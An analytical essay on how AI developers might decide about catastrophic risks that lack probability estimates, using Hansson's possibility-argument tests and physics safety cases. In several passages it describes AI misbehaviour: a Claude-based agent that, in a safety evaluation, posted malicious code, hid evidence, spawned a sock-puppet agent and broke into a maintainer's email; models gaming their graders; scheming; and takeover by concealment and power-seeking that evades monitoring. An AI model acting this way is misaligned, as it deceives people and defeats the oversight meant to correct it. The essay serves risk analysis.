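# Catastrophic risks without probability estimates and AI development decisions

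## What a plausibility argument shows and which decisions it could change

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Critics, and some of the people closest to these companies, warn that a future model could cause a catastrophe such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can work out its frequency from past cases. Critics often rely instead on a plausibility argument, which is a description of a credible route to the harm with no estimate of how likely it is. Developers still have to decide whether to train the next model, whether to release it and with what protections, and the standard methods for making risky choices require probabilities. It is not obvious which of these decisions a plausibility argument should change, or by how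 much.

Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he meant that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and that nobody, including Donald Trump, could stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the mechanism, which starts with training. Developers reward a model for scoring highly on a task, which is not quite the same as rewarding it for helping, and more capable models learn to game the grading.

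Neither that opening sentence nor Christiano's warning two months earlier of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), included a number. According to Wells, Christiano said later in the Toronto lecture that it was hard to say what counts as high, and then called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions.

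These figures are compatible because they cover different periods and are based on different assumptions about how developers will act. A developer deciding whether to slow down cannot treat 10% as fixed, because the figure partly reflects a guess about whether developers will slow down. The developer needs a probability for each option and the difference between them.

### From possibility to probability

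People who argue about AI catastrophe often confuse four claims. A harm is logically possible when its description contains no contradiction, which excludes almost nothing. It is physically possible when the laws of nature, and the machines people could build under them, allow it. It has a credible route when someone has set out the steps by which it would come about and there is some reason to believe each step. It has a stated probability when someone has given a number for how likely a defined event is over a defined period.

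A model could logically game its graders by getting a high score without doing the task, because the score and the task are different things. Whether real training can produce such a model is an empirical question, and one clear case would show that it can. Christiano described something close to one, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Field recounts that an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the human who maintained the software got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent deceived a bystander rather than a grader, but the case is enough to show that a model could deceive people to finish a task.

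Takeover would require many more steps. In one version, training on scores leaves a model with a goal its developers did not intend. A more capable successor works out that its supervisors might correct it or switch it off, so it conceals what it is doing and gathers enough access and resources that nobody can stop it. The Claude incident supports the concealment step. It is weak evidence that a model could gain that much power, because fooling one software maintainer is much easier than holding out against a government. One incident also cannot show that training on scores was the cause.

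Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, sort the claims in such arguments into observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes, in order of increasing distance from direct evidence. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. Anyone arguing that AI could cause human extinction has to explain how a failure starts, how it spreads, why people fail to contain it and why the survivors could never recover, and good evidence for the first step does not support the last. Christiano's warning requires less, since a takeover as he defines it could leave people alive, but it still depends on the steps between deceit in a test and power over governments.

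Mere possibility arguments, as Hansson (2005) calls them in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, are at the weak end of the scale. They draw a conclusion about what to do from the bare possibility that an action may lead to some consequence. Hansson illustrates a common way to answer such arguments with a conversation about smoking. A friend warns a smoker that cigarettes can kill, and the smoker answers that newspapers report the same about eggs, meat and milk. The friend replies that those dangers are all quite uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers prematurely.

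The reply works because researchers have had many smokers to study. There is no population of superhuman AI systems, so a critic of frontier AI facing the same challenge can describe the route in more detail or give a probability based on judgment. Christiano has done both. His probability makes the claim easier to compare with others, but it does not add evidence for the route.

### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

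Economists and decision theorists have separate words for the smoker's 50% and Christiano's 10%. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainties that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. People facing a risk know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. They lack this knowledge under uncertainty, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Knight also noticed that people easily blur the difference by expressing their confidence in an opinion as a number of successes in a given number of trials, and then feeling towards it as they would towards any other probability.

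Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, reserved "uncertainty" for decisions in which the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. In most real decisions, the probabilities are neither fully known nor completely unknown, and later writers often use the word more loosely to include probabilities known only imprecisely. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that almost all decisions are made under uncertainty in this looser sense, and that the clear cases of risk are textbook ones with fair dice and coins. A company board that hears an exact figure from an expert, such as "10%" from Christiano, is still deciding under uncertainty, because experts make mistakes and a sensible listener allows for them.

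Decision-makers may lack more than probabilities. Hansson speaks of "great uncertainty" when they may also not know what their options are, what consequences could follow, whether they can rely on the experts, or how to value the outcomes. He was writing about nanotechnology, but the description fits frontier AI rather well. A developer considering a pause may not know whether its rivals would join in, and nobody has a complete list of what a superhuman system might do. Policy analysts use a related term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities and often the possible outcomes. Christiano might be settled on 10%, but the decision would still be deeply uncertain if the people who had to make it together could not agree on a figure.

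The usual rule for choosing among risky options is to pick the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hansson compares a 0.001 chance of an event that kills 50 people with a 0.1 chance of an event that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 for the large accident and 0.1 for the small one, so under this rule we should accept the risk of the large accident. But if 0.001 is only a guess, and the true probability could be ten times higher or lower, the large accident's expected deaths could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5, and we can't use the rule to choose between the two risks.

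Hansson has doubts about the rule even when the numbers are exact. Its most common defence is that it gives the best total over many cases. If a region expects 400 road deaths a year without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them, making them compulsory will prevent about 100 deaths a year. The losses from a nuclear war would not average out this way, because there is no long run of similar cases to offset them. Many decision theorists would answer that a version of the rule follows from consistency requirements on single choices, without appealing to the long run. Either way, the rule needs probabilities, which a plausibility argument does not supply.

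### Five decisions

A warning about AI catastrophe can bear on at least five decisions: whether to train a model, deploy it, add safeguards, delay, or stop altogether. They differ a great deal in what caution costs and in how easily the developer can change course. (A model's weights, in the table, are the numbers that training produces; anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.)

| Decision | What caution costs if the danger is not real | How easily the developer can change course |
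|---|---|---|
| Train | The benefits of the new model and of the research it makes possible | Training can start later, but once a model exists thieves can copy it |
| Deploy | Revenue, and whatever users would have gained | The developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not weights that people have downloaded |
| Add safeguards | Staff time, computing power, some harmless requests refused | Easily: the developer can loosen them |
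| Delay | Months of benefits, perhaps ground lost to rivals | Work can resume, though the lost time does not come back |
| Stop | All the benefits of further development | With difficulty, as staff and investors move elsewhere |

The same argument can therefore be strong enough for one of these decisions and too weak for another. Hansson illustrates how the evidence people demand depends on the stakes. Someone who opens a revolver, checks it carefully and concludes that it is empty may say that he *knows* it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. The evidence is the same, but a mistake would now kill him, and he loses nothing by refusing.

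A plausibility argument can be enough to justify some safeguards, even though they have drawbacks. A developer concerned about deceptive agents can limit their permissions, monitor what they do and keep them off outside websites without believing that takeover is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automated limits can interrupt a hazardous activity before anyone fully understands its causes. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025, when it put stricter protections on a model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. An argument for stopping all development would have to be much stronger, since stopping gives up every later benefit and is hard to undo.

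A safeguard that is easy to add is worth adding only if it works against the danger in question, and some plausibility arguments imply that it would not. For example, if a model can deceive its supervisors, monitoring by those supervisors is a poor defence. A developer may have good reason to add the safeguard but none to think it is enough.

Christiano's own recommendation falls between a safeguard and a stop. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly six to 12, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). This would preserve the option of slowing down later for safety. If a company slowed down while its security was weak, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Part of this case rests on past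 events. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the algorithmic work. A pause can be reversed, unlike the theft of an algorithm. Someone who puts the takeover risk well below 10% could accept this reasoning if they think developers may one day need to slow down. Christiano, who was speaking as a private citizen, conceded that few others share his view.

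### Waiting for proof, or acting on everything

Hansson thinks full scientific proof is the wrong standard when someone has to make a decision about a danger, and that ignoring every early sign that falls short of it would be neither rational nor morally defensible. This matters for warnings like Christiano's, where it is natural to ask for proof first. The standard is right in science, where requiring proof from whoever claims a new phenomenon keeps researchers from following many false leads. But proof can be very hard to get even for ordinary hazards. As a rule of thumb, epidemiological studies reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. So if a disease kills one person in ten, an exposure could kill one more person in every hundred and researchers might never detect it. That is far above the limits people usually propose for an acceptable risk of death, which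 are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

The difficulty is worse for AI catastrophe because nobody can run a controlled experiment that ends in human extinction. Researchers can measure intermediate steps. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring, for example, how often supervisors detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to respond. But only extinction itself would prove the final step, so a developer that waits for proof of the whole route has in effect decided never to act on it.

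The opposite worry is that if a mere possibility counts as a reason, there will be too many reasons to act on. Hansson observes that people can construct an unlimited number of such arguments, since almost any action could lead to a social conflict that ends in war. They can also construct them in a technology's favour. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology promised cheap solar energy and an end to major diseases, and Hansson found that enthusiasts and opponents were each fully aware of the uncertainty in the other side's predictions but played down the uncertainty in their own. AI developers can likewise answer the possibility of an AI takeover with the possibility that the delayed model would have cured cancer. These arguments support opposite decisions about whether to build the model, so a company cannot act on all of them.

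Sienicki and Sienicki take extinction seriously but deny that every imaginable scenario deserves equal priority. They would weigh the quality of the evidence, the plausibility of the causal story, competing risks and opportunity costs. That seems right, but it leaves open how to sort the arguments when nobody has probability estimates. Hansson designed his two tests for this purpose.

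## How to test an argument that rests on possibility

Hansson describes two forms of the mere possibility argument, neither of which includes a probability. In the negative form, an action A can lead to a consequence B, B should not happen, so nobody should do A. In the positive form, A can lead to B, B should happen, so somebody should do A. "Don't train this model, because it could escape our control" is a negative argument, and "train it, because it could cure cancer" is a positive one.

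The mere possibility of harm is sometimes enough to decide against an action. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down. Hansson contrasts this with research on nanodevices that would carry a drug to the organ that needs it. Someone wants to stop the research because the devices could have severe toxic effects that doctors would discover only after years of use. That is possible, but the devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. Stopping the research could therefore deprive patients of a cure, whereas the visitor gives up only a moment's fun by putting the pistol down.

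In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson argues that the supply of arguments resting on possibility is endless because causes produce effects in branching and often chaotic ways. Only a small selection of these arguments reaches the public, and it is likely to be biased when one side of a dispute has more money or passion than the other.

Many of the possibilities these arguments rest on are not specific to the decision at hand. One check is to ask whether the same argument applies equally well to other technologies. If it does, the possibility is part of the background uncertainty of doing anything, and we can mostly ignore it.

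### Alternative effects and alternative causes

In Hansson's test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite consequence of the same action. Suppose someone argues that A could lead to a bad outcome B. The argument fails if A could also lead to a good outcome B′ that is "not less plausible" than B and at least as urgent to bring about as B is to prevent. For example, new nanotechnology could lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, but it could also lead to implants that let disabled people move and feel again. If the two outcomes are equally urgent, the good one cancels the objection to A but gives no reason to go ahead with A.

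Applying the test can take several rounds. Critics of nanotechnology warned that armies could attack with insect-sized flying robots. A defender can reply that the robots could also gather intelligence, and that countries with reliable intelligence about each other may be less likely to go to war. The critic can answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and the defender can respond that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't say which side is right. The exchange is useful because it exposes both sides' assumptions, such as that better weapons make war more likely or more destructive.

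Under the test of alternative causes, an argument against doing A fails if an equally bad outcome is no less plausible without A. Some people objected that nanotechnology could create a "nano divide" between those who have it and those who do not. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whichever one received the money instead. The test also applies to arguments based on possible benefits. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology. Until someone outlines a credible solution, the hope of cheap fresh water supports research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

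Both tests depend on the phrase "not less plausible", which looks like a comparison of probabilities. Hansson explains in a note that the condition is met if B′ is at least as plausible as B, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. Nobody therefore has to restate the argument in terms of plausibility, which he admits would arguably bring probabilities in "through the backdoor". The condition is meant to stop people from arguing from bare possibilities when they have probabilities, or something like them, that point the other way.

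I think this is only partly successful as an escape from probability.

Judging that one outcome is more plausible than another takes much less knowledge than giving each a number, but it is still a judgment about likelihood. It also doesn't help when the more plausible outcome is the less urgent one. Suppose cures are more plausible than a takeover, but a takeover would be much worse. Neither possibility defeats the argument based on the other, because cures are less urgent and a takeover is less plausible. Weighing the two arguments against each other would take numbers.

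The rule for outcomes that nobody can rank has a different drawback. The less people know, the more often they will be unable to say which of two outcomes is more plausible, so an argument can fail just because people know too little. The opposite argument can fail just as easily for the same reason, and the remedy is to learn more about both.

### The five-step procedure

In 2011 Hansson built the two tests into a longer procedure:

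1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the tests of alternative effects and alternative causes.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are, by their novelty, their lack of limits in space and time, and their interference with complex systems.
5. Use hypothetical retrospection to find a course of action that will be defensible afterwards.

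Scientific evaluation can end a scare quickly. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed polymerised form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth and destroy all life. Its alleged properties were chemically implausible, and scientists soon showed that it did not exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism took more work to evaluate, since science can't prove that a vaccine will never contribute to autism in anyone. Hansson points out that researchers could still compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people and look for a plausible mechanism. They found no difference in autism and no such mechanism. It remains possible that the vaccine causes autism, but it is equally possible that eating ice cream with strawberries does, or that the vaccine protects against autism.

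The marks of seriousness in the fourth step are reasons to keep paying attention to an argument that nobody has refuted. If a danger is novel, we have little experience to show where the damage would stop. If the damage has no limit in space or time, there may be no unaffected place or later period in which to recover. Complex systems, such as ecosystems, can have reactions to a disturbance that are hard to predict.

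Hansson's *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) explains the last step. Before deciding, you imagine various ways the future could turn out and ask whether your decision would still look morally acceptable in each. You judge it by your present values and by what you knew when you made it. This is different from avoiding regret, because someone who turned down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms and still think the decision was right at the time.

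Hansson's rule of thumb is to look, for each option, for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. If no option is acceptable in every future, you choose the one whose worst case is the least unacceptable. His example is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can still defend the alarm, because it could have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may wish they had installed a far more expensive sprinkler system, but can answer that a fire was unlikely and that the sprinklers would have made other investments impossible. So the method doesn't require every precaution.

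### Loss of control over automated AI research

Suppose a developer plans to hand most of its AI research to an AI system, which would design and train its own successors. A critic says that people could permanently lose control of such a system. Developers already use models in their research, so the plan itself is plausible.

There are several opposing arguments. Automated research could speed up medicine or find better ways to control AI. A developer that refuses to automate its research could fall behind a less careful one.

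The scientific evaluation then breaks the critic's argument into parts. Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for an autonomous system to pose an existential risk: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. A system that trains its own successors needs computing power and permission to change models, so it would have a good deal of autonomy and access almost by definition. Whether it would resist being switched off or outmanoeuvre its supervisors is a separate question. One agent's deception of a software maintainer is some evidence of strategic competence, though on a small scale.

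Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Automated research could widen this gap by making capabilities grow faster than oversight. But they say that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a growing gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Delegating research to a system doesn't show this either if people can still overrule or replace the system. The developer therefore needs to know, more specifically, whether it could take the research back after the system had been running it for a year.

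Under the test of alternative effects, medical cures are a weak reply to the critic. They may be at least as plausible as loss of control, but they are arguably less urgent, because a delayed cure still helps everyone except those who die waiting, while a permanent loss of control cannot be undone. A better reply is that the automated researcher might discover how to keep AI under control, which would be about as urgent as avoiding the loss. However, the developer would have to trust those discoveries, and the dispute is about whether it can trust the system. The reply is much stronger if people can check the results themselves, so it works better against a ban on all automation than against a warning about automation without checks.

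The test of alternative causes gives different results for different decision-makers. If a rival would automate its own research anyway, with the same safeguards or worse, loss of control may be no less plausible if this developer holds back. The critic's argument would then fail as advice to this developer, though it could still succeed as advice to a government that can restrain all developers.

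An argument that passes these tests scores highly on seriousness. No earlier technology has taken over its own development, humans would lose control permanently, and the AI system would be acting on economies and governments, which are among the most complex systems.

A developer using hypothetical retrospection could compare three options: automating research without special limits, automating it with limits, and not automating it. Unlimited automation is hardest to defend in a future where control is lost, because the developer had a specific warning and could have restricted the system's permissions without giving up much. Limited automation is hardest to defend if the system evaded the limits, especially if the only safeguard was monitoring that the developer knew a deceptive system could fool. The developer would have a better defence if people had kept the ability to take the research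 back and had decided in advance what evidence would make them do so. Refusing to automate is hardest to defend in a future where a careless rival took the lead and caused a disaster that a careful developer might have prevented.

This is enough to reject unlimited automation, but not to decide between automating with limits and waiting. Hansson wants each imagined judgment to use whatever probabilities were available at the time, so a developer that believed Christiano's 10% estimate would find limited automation harder to defend than one that had heard only a scenario with no probability attached.

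### The argument against stopping

The same test applies to the opposite argument, that developers should continue because stopping AI development could deprive the world of cures for major diseases or let worse actors take the lead.

The first step in a scientific evaluation would be to separate the cures that need a more capable general-purpose model from those that could come from existing models or from narrower systems built for medicine. Hansson's point about desalination applies here. Without a credible outline of how the next frontier model would produce a cure, the hope of a cure supports medical research in general. Such an outline would make the argument much stronger. The claim about worse actors needs similar detail about who they are, how far behind they are, and what they would do with the lead.

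The test of alternative causes weakens the argument that a developer should continue because worse actors might overtake it during a pause. Those actors could also benefit if the developer continues, by stealing its work, which is why Christiano wants security fixed first. If theft is at least as plausible as being overtaken, the fear of worse actors is not a reason for a developer with weak security to continue. The argument is stronger when the developer has good security and its rivals are close behind.

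Applying the test of alternative effects shows that a stop could also have good effects, such as an agreement among developers or safer models that deliver the same cures later. Whether these are as plausible as the bad effects depends heavily on the kind of stop. A six-month pause postpones cures, whereas a permanent stop could mean that some are never developed.

Under Hansson's criteria, losing cures to a delay in AI development is a less serious concern, though not when judged by the number of lives at stake. Deaths from disease are not novel, and the delay is temporary if work resumes. Domination by a worse actor could be novel and permanent, but only if advanced AI would give whoever controls it enormous power. Much of the case that humans could lose control of AI rests on the same premise. Someone who dismisses an AI takeover because AI could never overpower governments therefore cannot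 consistently warn that a rival could use AI to dominate the world.

A pause in AI development would be hardest to defend in hindsight if the danger turned out to be small and the pause outlasted the reasons for it. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily deferred certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In February 1975 they agreed that the dangers were manageable, and they resumed with safeguards. By contrast, in the early 1980s, countries trying to keep HIV out of the blood supply imposed lifetime bans on donations from men who have sex with men. Many of those countries still had the bans in 2020, although better blood tests had made lifetime exclusion unnecessary. A developer could defend a pause more easily if it had said at the outset what would end it.

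The argument from loss of control is strong against automation without limits, and the argument from forgone benefits is strong against a permanent stop. The two do not cancel out, because a developer could accept both and reject both policies. They conflict over the options in between, where the choice depends on how likely each outcome is.

### Counting arguments for scheming

People also disagree about whether a given argument shows more than a mere possibility. One example is scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming, as distinct from takeover, at about 25%, which he called "a rough stab". The estimate applies if the model pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than human level, and if developers train it with baseline methods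 on varied, long, real-world tasks.

One argument he discussed is a counting argument. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score well in training, because scoring well would help it gain power to pursue that goal, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. If correct, this argument would show that scheming is likely and not just possible.

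Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to give the right answers on new examples, while one that overfits can give any answers, so there are vastly more ways to overfit. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

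One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost all the functions that fit those examples get most new problems wrong. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. The proportion of these that also get at least half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that generalise badly, but ordinary training does not produce them.

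According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how you divide up the outcomes. If you divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. The principle works for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each side equally often.

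Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a "hazy" version of the argument more convincing. In this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further story about why training would avoid them. He admitted that this was "not especially principled". They answered that there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit.

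The parody is a good objection to counting goals and treating each as equally likely, but it is less convincing as evidence that models will not scheme. Researchers detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, but a schemer would do well on those too, because it is trying to look good. Engineers also spent decades finding training methods that generalise, so their success doesn't show that the same methods will prevent scheming, a different problem that nobody has yet had to solve.

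Belrose and Pope answer the point about testing by arguing that a model has no true goal hidden behind its behaviour, only habits that people may describe as a goal. On this view, having good goals just means behaving well across the situations a model is likely to meet. They also argue that scheming would require long chains of reasoning and sudden changes in behaviour, which neural networks tend not to learn. The dispute is therefore about what training produces inside a model, which counting can't settle.

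If the counting argument fails, scheming is again only a possibility with a described mechanism, and Hansson's procedure still applies to it. Carlsmith's 25% estimate would then rest on other arguments and on his judgment. He also notes that a model could fake good behaviour without scheming, if it only wants a high score on its current task. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI trained by methods like today's would have alien preferences and kill everyone. It says they rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could falsify.

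### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists have twice had to consider whether an experiment could destroy the world, and their work shows what is needed to refute such a possibility. At Los Alamos in the 1940s, some feared that an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread until it consumed the atmosphere. Others worried about the oceans.

Emil Konopinski and his colleagues examined the reactions that could spread the fire. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to propagate at all, and that an unlimited chain reaction was less likely still. They used well-established physics to refute a necessary step in the scenario, so nobody had to weigh the end of the world against the benefits of the bomb. The refutation was not quite complete, because they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated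 way than their analysis allowed. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, draws attention to the closing line of their report, where they called further work on the subject "highly desirable".

In 1959 a magazine reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2002) finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The Los Alamos analysis contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

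As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the report. Kent infers that Compton probably did say what was reported, and that he really thought a risk of about three in a million was borderline acceptable for getting the bomb in wartime. The physical argument was strong, and the number made it look weaker and more precise than it was.

### Colliders and strange matter

The other case concerned particle colliders, particularly the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. Critics feared it could create a "killer strangelet", a clump of a hypothetical substance called strange matter that would convert the Earth into strange matter too.

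Kent lists five conditions that would all have to hold for the collider to cause a catastrophe: stable strange matter exists, negatively charged clumps of it are stable enough, the collider can make them, a clump survives the collisions that slow it down in ordinary matter, and it then fuses with atomic nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, but if those three were true, the last two would be plausible.

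Cosmic rays also provided evidence that depended less on theory. They have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and the stars are still there. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast, while one made in a head-on collision in a machine could be slow and so more likely to react. Arnon Dar and colleagues avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets made in those collisions would slow down and end up inside new stars, which would explode. From the observed rate of supernovae, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a quick catastrophe over RHIC's ten years was less than two in 100 million.

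One group of physicists put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would kill everyone at no more than one in 50 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied the bound by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that the authorities would have approved RHIC if they had known that it would kill exactly 120 people. A second group at first described a bound of one in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it.

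Kent thought the true risk was far below these figures. If current theory is right, it is zero. A bound only sets a maximum for the risk, and he objected that people had treated these bounds as reassuring on their own. He proposed asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly as high as the bound. If not, we need a better bound or some other argument.

### When the safety argument could be wrong

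Even a much lower figure would have left a problem, because the calculation itself could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the consequences in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The rest of the formula covers the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is.

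Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. We think a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, at one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability. The case where it is flawed contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

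A one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers, who had the right theory, left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

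RHIC's safety case also had a flaw. Dar's paper needed around 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument, far more than the upper limit it gave for the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found the actual flaw in the appeal to our survival. Even if planets were often destroyed, any observers would be on a surviving one, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, but RHIC had already been running for five years on the flawed argument.

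The same problem affects even the smallest probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The chance that someone has made a mistake is much larger than that, regardless of the physics.

According to Ord and colleagues, a flaw in an argument could in general just as well mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher, but when the claimed risk is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. Allowing for a flaw therefore raises the estimate in that case, and lowers it when an argument claims that disaster is nearly certain. It hardly changes moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

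Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two possibilities balance. This is in effect Hansson's test of alternative causes. It also helps explain why Hansson accepts that evidence from cosmic rays was enough to dismiss the fear of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), while Ord and colleagues wanted more analysis before it started. They disagree about how much danger specific to the machine remains after physicists have given their best arguments.

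Adding independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt. In a 2008 study of hypothetical black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three arguments, all of which would have to fail for the disaster to happen. First, several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. In that case, cosmic rays would have produced similar black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. Third, if the black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

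### Why AI has no comparable bound

AI developers can't yet make an argument like this. The physicists could start from tested theories of nuclear reactions and work out what a bomb would do to the air. AI researchers know which algorithm they use to train a model, but they have no settled theory for predicting what goals or habits the training will produce. Carlsmith and his critics disagree about what it will produce. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

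AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic ray evidence, because there is no long natural record of superhuman AI systems for us to observe. The good record of earlier models is relevant, but those models were weaker, and the worry is about what changes as systems become stronger. Unlike a strangelet, a scheming model would try to behave well whenever it thought someone was watching, so tests of AI have a weakness that physics experiments do not.

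If a developer claimed that the risk from a model was one in a million, the formula would show how much to trust that figure. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's argument had a one in ten chance of being flawed, and that there was a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe if it was. The total risk would be about one in a thousand. If better testing lowered the original estimate to one in a billion, the total would barely change. To reduce it, the developer would have to find independent reasons to think the model is safe, or make sure that a mistake about the model would not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

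## Precautionary principles

Nobody can yet rule out an AI catastrophe or reliably bound its probability, and a common response to such a threat is "better safe than sorry". A precautionary principle is any rule that calls for protective action against a serious threat before scientists have settled whether the threat exists or how large it is. Such rules are motivated partly by past experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded hazards such as asbestos because nobody had proved that they caused disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

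The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

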